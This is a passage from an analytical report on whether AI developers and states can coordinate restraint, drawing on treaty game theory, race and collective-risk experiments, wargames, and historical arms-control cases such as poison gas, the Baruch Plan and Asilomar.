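| **Total gain if all ten joined** | 2 | 20 | 50 |

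When restraint is very valuable, two parties are enough to make it worth their while, and the other eight can leave it to them.

Trade penalties can change this. In the original example, a party gains 0.7 by staying out, so a penalty of 0.8 on every non-member would bring in all ten. But there must be enough members to impose it. If each member's sanctions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.1, four members can inflict only 0.4, which is too little. Once there are eight members, the penalty reaches 0.8 and the last two join. The treaty could stay at four members or grow to ten, depending on whether it reaches the tipping point. The members must also be willing to bear their own losses from the sanctions, and joining must end the penalty. The chip restrictions that Amodei wants for China would not encourage it to join an agreement if they stayed in place after it joined.

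Members could also pay outsiders to join, and the ozone treaty used both payments and penalties. A fifth member would give the first four a total benefit of 1.2, so they could pay it 0.8 to join and everyone would be better off. They could also pay all six outsiders 0.75 each and still have 0.875 apiece, compared with 0.2 before. But if one of the four then left, the other three would still gain slightly by continuing to pay, and the one that left would get 2.7 instead of 0.875. Payments on this scale therefore work only if the first members can bind themselves to stay.

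The parties could also agree that the treaty takes effect only when all ten have joined. Each would then get 2 by signing and nothing by refusing, so each should sign. But if one refused, the other nine would get 1.7 each by going ahead without it and nothing by letting the treaty fail. A holdout that expects them to go ahead can stay out and get 2.7. A minimum of four is credible, because three members would lose by going ahead without a fourth. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their minimum, and he suggests that minimum-membership clauses mostly assure the first parties that they won't be acting alone.

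Agreements might also grow if they begin with modest demands. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) finds that membership can start small and become large over time when members cooperate only partly. But agreements with many members tend to be shallower and shorter-lived than those with few.

Barrett's model may not fit AI very well, because it assumes that each party's restraint helps by the same amount. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on the most capable system, whoever owns it. If four of ten developers hold back and the other six keep working at the frontier, the world may be hardly any safer. In an example where each developer gets a benefit of 3 only if all ten hold back, none can free ride, because the benefit disappears as soon as one leaves. An agreement among all ten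 is then stable, but a single capable developer that doesn't believe in the danger can block it. AI developers could therefore have less reason to free ride than Barrett's countries but be more vulnerable to one holdout.

### Which of these cases is the real one

Models can identify facts that would decide whether restraint lasts, such as how the danger compares with the profit from speed, how long a company can hide its progress, whether it expects rivals to respond, what inspectors would learn and how many parties have to agree. Gan's attempt to separate the effect of competition from the effect of the hazard externality also showed how much the results depend on the inputs. But models can't establish those facts. The values of α, β and *g* above are examples, and nobody has measured them for any AI company.

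The parties may also disagree about which game they are playing. In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, the two firms face the same hazard, and both know it. If one developer believes the hazard is 0.3 and another believes it is 1.2, the first expects to do best by racing and the second, if it is ahead, by slowing down. Those two estimates differ by a factor of four, and the sceptics and the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study disagreed by far more than that.

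Companies' behaviour only partly shows what they believe, because different beliefs can lead to the same behaviour. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic may have carried on because it thought that the danger was small, that its own precautions were good enough or that rivals would not follow if it stopped. Each explanation calls for a different remedy.

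## Laboratory experiments and tabletop exercises

In an experiment, researchers set the payoffs, so they know which game the players are playing and can test whether people behave as the formal race models predict.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a race for "technological supremacy". Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

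Unsafe moves also earned more in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But a winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. At a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

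Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play Safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60, but from the second round on, 56 per cent of moves were Unsafe in both treatments. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured by their choices among gambles, did not predict their moves either.

The researchers added the 10 per cent treatment later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. In this treatment, 64 per cent of moves were Unsafe. The difference is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and not significant after adjustment for age, sex, nationality and attitudes to risk. The researchers ran the treatments one after another, and 69 per cent of participants in the 10 per cent treatment were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment, so it is hard to say how much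 of the difference was due to the lower risk.

The rules may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Suppose that a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and that the rival always plays Safe. A player can then expect to earn:

| Maximum risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Unsafe once** | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 109 | 49 | 12 |

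If the rival does not respond, one Unsafe move is enough to win, and its risk is low even when the maximum is 90 per cent. Real rivals do respond, so a player who edges ahead cannot count on staying there. But the prize is worth far more than the rounds leading up to it, so the first Unsafe move is always tempting.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their planned hypotheses, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to their opponents. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In a second analysis, which accounted for some pairs being generally more reckless than others, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the difference was not quite statistically significant.

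The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was significant in only some versions of the analysis. Among players who had just played Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play it again. The researchers found these patterns after the fact, and a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

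If people really do respond to their opponents' moves, they may copy caution as well as recklessness, so one company's visible restraint could spread. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, one starting Safe and the other Unsafe. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the only stable strategy was to start Safe and then copy. However, the model fitted the real players best when the researchers assumed a great deal of randomness in the players' choices.

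The main reason for caution in applying the experiment to AI is that the risk was private. A setback cost the winner their earnings but didn't affect the loser, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone. Because no one else bore any of the risk, even a selfish player had reason to consider all of it. If the risk were shared, a selfish player would consider only part of the harm, and could be harmed even after playing Safe. But people might also be more careful if they could ruin someone else, and a shared risk would give both players a reason to make a deal. Players in the experiment couldn't talk to each other. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how many of the Unsafe moves competition caused.

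### When the whole group can lose

Climate researchers have studied shared losses for longer. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave €40 to each student in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it didn't, everyone risked losing what they had left. A fair share was €20, so if everyone paid that amount, each student kept €20.

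| Risk of losing everything if the group falls short | 90% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected money for someone who pays nothing in a group that falls short** | €4 | €20 | €36 |
| **Groups that reached the target** | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At 10 per cent, the groups did not really fail to coordinate, because spending €20 to remove a 10 per cent chance of losing €40 is a bad bargain. At 90 per cent, paying was clearly worthwhile, yet half the groups still narrowly missed the target. Agreeing that the danger was large therefore helped a great deal but was not enough. Similarly, a government that puts the risk from AI at 1 per cent may see no reason to give up much, while one that expects disaster may restrain its AI development and the total effort may still fall short.

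Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, then tested which kind of uncertainty does the most damage. Scott Barrett is the economist who developed the treaty model in which four of ten parties join. The experiment used 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, the group had to buy 150 chips, or each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

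In other versions, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the number of chips required could be anything from 100 to 200, or both were uncertain. A spinning wheel settled the unknown values after the students had bought their chips. Each version had ten groups:

| | Groups that avoided the loss | Average pledge per person | Average contribution per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing uncertain** | 8 of 10 | 14.7 chips | 15.1 chips |
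| **Size of loss uncertain** | 10 of 10 | 14.4 chips | 15.6 chips |
| **Threshold uncertain** | 0 of 10 | 15.8 chips | 7.7 chips |
| **Both uncertain** | 0 of 10 | 15.5 chips | 8.0 chips |

Of the students who knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, while about four in five of those who didn't know it bought fewer than they had pledged. Pledges were slightly higher in the groups that failed, so they did little to predict what people would do. This is a reason to be cautious about the AI declarations since Bletchley, which required almost nothing of their signatories and do not identify a point where the danger begins.

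In a questionnaire after the game, students who knew the threshold also reported more trust in the others. Barrett and Dannenberg think this is because each could see that the others had a strong reason to keep their word. Risk aversion had no visible effect on what students did, much as in the AI race experiment.

### Why the location of the danger matters more than its size

The difference comes from what a student loses by secretly buying one fewer chip. Suppose the group is on course to buy exactly as many chips as it needs to be safe, and a student considers buying one fewer to save €1.

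- If the threshold is known to be 150, the missing chip causes the disaster. The student saves €1 and loses €15.05.
- If only the size of the loss is uncertain, the missing chip still causes the disaster. The student saves €1 and loses at least €10.05.
- If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the missing chip raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The student saves €1 and loses, on average, €0.15 from the added risk and €0.05 from the missing chip, or €0.20 in all.

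In the last case, a student who leaves out a chip saves €1 while the group as a whole loses €2, so everyone would be better off if they bought all the chips. But each student gains €0.80 by leaving one out. The students are in something like a stag hunt when the threshold is known, and back in a prisoner's dilemma when it is uncertain.

AI developers look more like the students who didn't know the threshold. Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of a system, or whether the next training run will cross it. A developer can therefore conclude, perhaps correctly, that one more run adds little danger. But if each of 20 runs adds one percentage point of risk, together they add 20. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the model by Fudenberg and Koh, pacing can be stable partly because the firms know where the safety threshold is. If they had to guess, the case for restraint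 might be weaker.

This doesn't mean that uncertainty always prevents cooperation. Let *X* be the loss from a disaster, *R* the width of the range in which the threshold might lie, *b* what a chip pays its buyer and *c* its cost. If every point in the range is equally likely, the last chip is worth buying for selfish reasons when

*X*/*R* + *b* > *c*.

With *X* at €15, the last €1 chip passes this test only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips, for example from 143 to 157. A later experiment supports the idea of a dividing line. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed when the uncertainty was below a certain value and fail when it was above it, and behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around that value. Barrett is pessimistic about the climate because, according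 to Climate Central, he thinks the uncertainty would have to be close to zero and scientists can't get it that low.

The dividing line suggests that better testing of AI systems could have little effect on cooperation for a long time and then a large one. If evaluators could show that systems below a certain level were safe and systems just above it were not, each developer would have a much stronger reason to stop there. MIRI's proposed cap on training runs would also give everyone a visible limit, but setting a limit by treaty doesn't make it dangerous to exceed. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that climate negotiators wanted science to determine the threshold because a politically chosen one would not be credible. A developer would not expect to cause a disaster by slightly exceeding MIRI's cap, so the cap would need to be backed by penalties.

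A larger loss has the same effect as a narrower range. In the experiment, a loss above €95 would have made the last chip worth buying even when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. The students started with only €31 each, so the experiment could not test a loss that large. A company that expected a training run to add one percentage point to the risk of its own destruction would stop if it valued its survival at more than 100 times what the run would earn. The collapse of cooperation in Magdeburg is therefore weak evidence about people who really believe that everyone could die. It is stronger evidence about developers who think the damage would be serious but survivable, or would fall mostly on others.

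The size of the loss also matters more than the groups' perfect record under uncertain losses might suggest. Those students all knew that the loss would be between €10 and €20, whereas the sceptics and the concerned forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study shared no such range. A party that expects a small enough loss will not think the last chip worth contributing, even if it knows exactly where the danger begins.

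### What helped groups succeed

Even an uncertain danger can make people do more than they otherwise would. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that students who didn't know the threshold still bought about half the chips that a fair share of 150 would have required, although a purely selfish player would have bought none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews later experiments, notes that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups with no threshold. Vague warnings about AI may therefore prompt some cooperation, though contributions in the Magdeburg game fell far short of what was needed to avert disaster.

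Communication can also help. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups, including culturally mixed ones, did better when members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. This helped by keeping the more cooperative players from giving up when the group fell behind, but it had no effect on committed free riders. Regular talks between Washington and Beijing could similarly keep officials who already want a deal from giving up, without persuading those who don't.

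In a variant of the Milinski game, inequality between members made groups worse at coordinating, while pledges helped. Every group that succeeded had evened out the differences between its members. For AI, that would mean those in the lead giving up more than those behind them.

One person could make a group fail even when everyone knew the threshold. In each of the two groups that failed in the basic Magdeburg game, a single student contributed far less than promised. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger from AI depends on the most capable system. If so, an AI agreement could be at least as fragile.

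### Exercises with states and companies

None of these games includes governments or investors. The students who play them spend a few euros of experimental money and answer to nobody, whereas a chief executive who pauses development has to explain the decision to a board. Tabletop exercises simulate more of these pressures. Participants act out a scenario over several turns while facilitators work out the consequences.

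Intelligence Rising is one of the best-known exercises about an AI race. Players act as the United States, China, and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all of which are trying to build radically transformative AI. The exercise began in 2018 as a free-form scenario and got firmer rules in 2019. Its facilitators oversaw 43 games in about four years from September 2020. They saw players repeatedly reach international agreements but struggle to make them hold. Unexpected crises could change the course of a game dramatically. These results give some support both to optimists, who expect people under pressure to look for a deal, and to pessimists, who doubt that people can keep one.

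The share of games that end in cooperation is not a base rate for the real world, because it depends on how dangerous the designers made the technology, how easily players could inspect each other and how the facilitators ruled when somebody cheated. Designers who believe that racing leads to disaster can write a game in which it does, and players may then cooperate because of the rules they were given.

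The reasons players give for their decisions may be more useful. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that much of the value of a wargame played only once or twice lies in how and why players make their decisions, and that the discussion afterwards is essential for learning this. An exercise could show that officials never thought to ask for inspections, or that a company's team misread a rival's pause as a trick. To learn what causes cooperation, designers would have to run many games under the same rules, changing one thing at a time. They could, for example, use officials and executives as players and have evaluators report every company's progress in only half the games.

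## How often states restricted a technology before it did harm

Governments negotiating over poison gas and atomic bombs had far more at stake than the players in any experiment or exercise. Their record can provide a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in a defined set of comparable past cases. The relevant outcome here is that states limited a technology before it did serious harm, since the coordination claim is roughly that they will do so for AI.

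### Twelve cases and a rule for counting them

For each technology, the table gives the dates when it became feasible, when it first did serious harm (deaths, injuries or lasting damage on a noticeable scale), and when states signed the first binding international limit on it. The table also shows whether the limit came before the harm, whether the states with the most to gain from the technology joined, and whether the limit held for twenty years.

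| Technology | Feasible | First serious harm | First binding limit | Limit came first? | Main powers joined? | Held 20 years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploding bullets** | 1867 | None before the limit | 1868 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Poison gas** | 1890s | 1915 | 1899 (shells only) | Yes | Yes, except the US | No |
| **Bombing from the air** | 1849 | 1914–15 | 1899 (for five years) | Yes | Most, at first | No |
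| **Biological weapons** | 1910s | About 1940 | 1925 (use only) | Yes | No | No |
| **Nuclear weapons** | 1945 | 1945 | 1963 (tests only) | No | In part | Mostly |
| **Weapons in Antarctica** | 1950s | None | 1959 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Weapons of mass destruction in orbit** | About 1960 | None | 1967 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Environmental modification in war** | 1960s | None proved | 1977 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
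| **Ozone-depleting chemicals** | 1930 | By 1985 | 1987 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Recombinant DNA** | 1972 | None known | None worldwide | – | – | – |
| **Blinding lasers** | Early 1990s | None | 1995 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Human reproductive cloning** | After 1996 | None known | 1998 (Europe only) | Yes | No | Yes |

Several entries are judgement calls. The United States seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to flood supply routes, but nobody has shown that this killed anyone. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, so the cloning entry uses the date of the first sheep cloned from an adult cell. Most verdicts on weapons follow *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022). That paper rates the 1925 ban on biological weapons more favourably than this report does, because the ban largely kept such weapons off the battlefields of the Second World War. Japan, which had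 signed the ban but not ratified it, spread plague in Chinese cities.

### How far the rate moves

Five of the twelve cases pass a strict test, with a yes in each of the last three columns: exploding bullets, Antarctica, weapons in orbit, environmental modification and blinding lasers. A looser test that also counts voluntary, national and regional limits adds recombinant DNA and cloning. The loosest test, which counts any limit that mostly held for twenty years even if the harm came first, adds nuclear weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals, biological weapons (through the treaty of 1972) and poison gas (through the treaty of 1993). These count even though some states refused to join and some later cheated.

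The right-hand column repeats the count for the five technologies whose users expected to gain the most: gas, aerial bombing, nuclear weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and recombinant DNA.

| | All twelve | The five most valuable |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict: binding, before harm, main powers in, held** | 5 (42%) | 0 |
| **Also voluntary, national or regional limits** | 7 (58%) | 1 |
| **Also limits that came after the first harm** | 11 (92%) | 4 |

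Which row applies to AI depends on how bad the first serious harm is likely to be. If it kills some people but leaves everyone else able to respond, a limit adopted afterward could still prevent a catastrophe, and the bottom row is encouraging. If the first serious harm is a permanent loss of control, a limit adopted afterward would not help. The strict row then applies, and it contains no successes for the most valuable technologies.

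The sample is also small. Even if the twelve cases had been chosen at random, a result of 42 per cent would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 68 per cent. They were not, and the rate changes with the cases included. Adding the bans on weapons on the moon and nuclear weapons on the seabed would raise the strict rate to 7 in 14, while adding armed drones and cyber weapons, which no treaty limits, would instead lower it to 5 in 14.

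### Limits that cost little and successes nobody remembers

Scharre and Lamberth's own, longer list covers 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They give no verdict on three. Of the other 41, they describe 26 (63 per cent) as at least generally successful and 3 as partly successful, while 12 failed, soon lapsed or later collapsed. But their test is whether states held back at all, even after years of harm. The list also includes only cases where arms control was attempted, and they note that states mostly compete in military technology without any.

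Scharre and Lamberth explain the pattern by whether states want a limit and whether one is feasible. Whether states want a limit depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its "perceived horribleness". A feasible limit needs a clear line, rules that armies can follow in practice, a way to see whether others comply, and preferably few states whose consent matters. A treaty's legal status makes little difference. Military value matters most, so states have kept nuclear weapons, which are more horrible than gas but also far more useful.

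The successes therefore tend to be cases where states gave up little. No great power needed weapons in Antarctica, and ground-based missiles could already do what bombs in orbit would have done. But states have also restricted weapons that were useful. Gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which is an advantage, and Scharre and Lamberth think that blinding lasers and environmental weapons would also have had military value.

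Other evidence suggests that restraint is more common than the famous treaties alone would indicate. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people forget the weapons that nobody built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust", and nobody built the physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, many of which still need proper investigation.

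Restraint is often hard to distinguish from lack of interest. Maas's examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, which were costly as well as dangerous, and electric cars, which he says lost out in America because petrol cars seemed more masculine, though weak batteries would explain their failure at least as well. He also credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, but the United States had renounced such methods on its own in 1972, five years before the convention. He responds to such doubts by arguing that hindsight also misleads in the other direction, because people assume that a technology a state has dropped could never have worked.

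AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if someone could have expected substantial value from a technology and held back because of harm that would fall on others. This is close to what AI developers would have to do about the hazard externality. One example is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. That value would presumably be spread across the world, so no single country has turned down anything like that much. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. None of the three was a race between rivals who each feared the other would win.

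### Poison gas, 1899 to 1915

The ban on asphyxiating gas shows that states can restrict a weapon before it does harm and still fail to prevent its use. In 1899, at The Hague, European powers banned projectiles that spread such gas, a weapon that no army had yet used on any scale. Germany fired shells filled with chemical irritants at British troops in October 1914 and 18,000 tear-gas shells at Russian positions the following January, both times without effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine into the French lines, where it killed or injured 6,000 men. When France and Britain protested, Germany answered that the ban covered only projectiles. Within months, British troops were also releasing gas from canisters.

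The diplomats had foreseen the danger but not the method. An AI treaty that capped the computing power used in training could fail in the same way if developers learned to build equally capable systems with less.

Fear of retaliation later did more to limit the use of poison gas than any treaty's wording. In the Second World War, Germany used gas extensively, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas. AI developers could make a similar threat, but as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, it would deter a rival only if a breach were detected in time.

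### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the offer arose and why it failed. The physicist Niels Bohr had warned Churchill and Roosevelt of an arms race in 1944. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. After Hiroshima, public fear, the memory of the war and campaigning by atomic scientists led people to take seriously ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

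The most detailed proposal was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which a group led by Robert Oppenheimer drafted for the State Department. The group did not think inspections would be enough, so it proposed a new United Nations authority that would own all the raw material for bombs, run every dangerous plant and supply fuel for peaceful reactors. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no state would be far ahead if the scheme broke down. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would rest on transparency and cooperation, not on immediate punishment.

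President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and changed it. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead", he told the UN on 14 June (quoted in Williams 2005). His version threatened violators with swift punishment and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, so Washington would have learned Soviet secrets before giving up anything important and could have walked away at that point.

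Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy them within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. That would have disarmed the United States before anyone had inspected the Soviet Union. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

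Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have saved the plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have seemed a mortal threat to the Soviet Union, the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The plan also had little support within the American government. Many officials wanted the bomb so that the United States could defend Europe with a smaller army, and most expected the American monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and neither had stopped work on its bombs. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American planners.

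Leaders on both sides understood what the bomb could do to a city, but many Americans did not fear a race they expected to win. Trump's confidence in America's lead over China looks similar. Agreeing that a weapon is dangerous is therefore not enough for states to coordinate if one side sees the race itself as safe.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying too heavily on the outcome, because this is a single case and one large shock could have changed it. They also had far less material on Soviet decisions than on American ones. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post, suggests that a powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Later events fit that reading, since states did found the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, though it is much weaker than the authority Oppenheimer's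 group wanted.

### Asilomar, 1975

Scientists controlled recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, without a treaty. The biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford first did this joining in 1972. They next planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists objected, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in which they asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest work.

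The following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the stronger the precautions had to be, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The participants ruled out a few experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these principles into guidelines for the work it funded. It relaxed them in later years as the experiments proved safer than many had feared.

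Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Asilomar as a precedent for pacing AI but argues that it probably won't carry over, because scientific rivals may restrain themselves while "commercial rivals rarely hold back". Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. One company's conduct doesn't establish a general pattern, but the scientists at Asilomar did face different circumstances. Berg's colleagues competed seriously for discoveries and prizes, but they had no investors to answer to. Genentech, which turned the technique into a business, was not founded until 1976. The general pause also lasted only about seven months, and everyone could expect to resume most of the work afterwards.

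### Blinding lasers, 1995

By the early 1990s, lasers that could permanently blind soldiers were close to practical use. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that are especially cruel or indiscriminate, added a protocol banning lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Many armed forces could build such a weapon, but none has fielded one.

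Scharre and Lamberth conclude from this that a ban made in advance has a better chance if it describes what a weapon is for and leaves out technical details, because negotiators are bad at predicting how a new technology will develop. The laser protocol does that, and in their view it also succeeded because it is so narrow. Armies may still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily, which achieves much the same effect in battle. The logic is a little strange, since a soldier may kill an enemy he is not allowed to blind, but governments could agree to the ban because they gave up so little.

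A ban based on purpose would be harder to apply to AI than to laser weapons. An army knows whether it has designed a laser to blind people, but a developer could unintentionally build a system that escapes control.

### Which of the five assumptions held

| | Baruch Plan | Asilomar | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared risk perception** | In part: both sides feared the bomb, but few Americans feared an early race | Yes, though scientists disagreed about the size of the risk | Yes, about a cruel injury |
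| **Verifiable commitments** | No | Barely tested | No inspections, and little need for them |
| **Restraint under competition** | No | Yes, for some months | Yes, at low cost |
| **Laggard compliance** | No: the Soviet Union kept building | Mostly | Yes |
| **Timely state action** | No | Yes, through national rules | Yes |

The two successes are weak evidence about verification, because hardly anyone was tempted to cheat. They do support optimism by showing that people can act on a danger, and act quickly, before it has hurt anyone. In the Baruch case, four assumptions failed and the fifth held only in part. These failures were far from independent, because mistrust between Washington and Moscow made inspections unacceptable and gave each side a reason to keep building, which made an effective rule impossible.

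### Whether AI belongs with any of these cases

A critic could argue that AI is too unlike these technologies for the comparison to be useful. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. "No gas" was a clear rule, but they think "no AI" would be about as workable as a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences from early nuclear technology. Private companies lead AI development, AI is already in use throughout the economy, its dangers are harder to picture, and its development is harder to verify. A state that can strike back after any nuclear attack also gains little from more bombs, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. Verfassungsblog adds that restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work with no profitable product along the way, or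 when a single institution controlled it.

Most of these differences make restraint harder, but a few make it easier. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that the great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and were less opposed. AI research was also more open than the bomb project had been, although frontier developers have since become more secretive.

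States can restrict AI without banning it as a whole. They never outlawed industrialisation, but they did limit several of its products. Scharre and Lamberth likewise think that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that limits on particular uses may be possible. Whether a restriction counts as coming before harm also depends on how broadly the technology is defined. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe the American missile that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, where Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. They cite a Military Times investigation that found an AI-driven targeting system had probably relied on outdated data that still listed the school as a military site. If that is right, it is too late for a limit on AI in targeting to come before serious harm, though a limit on superintelligence still could.

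Anyone who discards the base rate because AI is unique must also discard the failures in it, including the Baruch Plan. The forecast would then depend on arguments about mechanisms, such as whether inspections expose too much or how many parties have to agree. The nuclear record is discouraging for agreements among more than two parties. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, reports that of the nine states with nuclear weapons, only the United States and Russia have ever negotiated limits on their arsenals. Several of their agreements weakened or collapsed once other countries' weapons began to matter. An AI agreement between the United States and China might likewise be stable only while no third country was close behind.

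Péczeli (2024) concludes that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies but not limit their development. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September helps manage competition, but a pause would have to limit development. Governments could draft a ban as narrow as the one on blinding lasers, covering only AI systems that develop their own successors. That would solve only part of the problem, because armies that gave up blinding lasers had other ways to win a battle, while OpenAI sees no way to stay at the frontier without such systems.

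## Holdouts and secret violations in past agreements

Parties that agree on a limit, however narrow, still have to deal with outsiders who won't join and members who cheat. The results have varied widely in past agreements on fission research, biological weapons, nuclear weapons and the ozone layer.

### The Paris team that published

In early 1939 physicists suspected that a splitting uranium atom might release neutrons. Those neutrons could split more atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep such results from Nazi Germany. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his attempt from letters, telegrams and interviews.

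On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. No cable came for weeks. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, told Joliot that he was also working on fission but did not mention secrecy. The French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing, but their group held back its papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a full proposal. Scientists would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

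Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a group in Washington promised to withhold its future results. Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted secrecy would work. Joliot refused. His team was as alarmed by Hitler as Weisskopf was, but thought a bomb was many years away and nuclear power for industry was much closer. They needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, and they didn't believe every laboratory would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. A mistaken news report had also led them to think Americans had already published. On 22 April, *Nature* published their estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The estimate led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research programmes followed.

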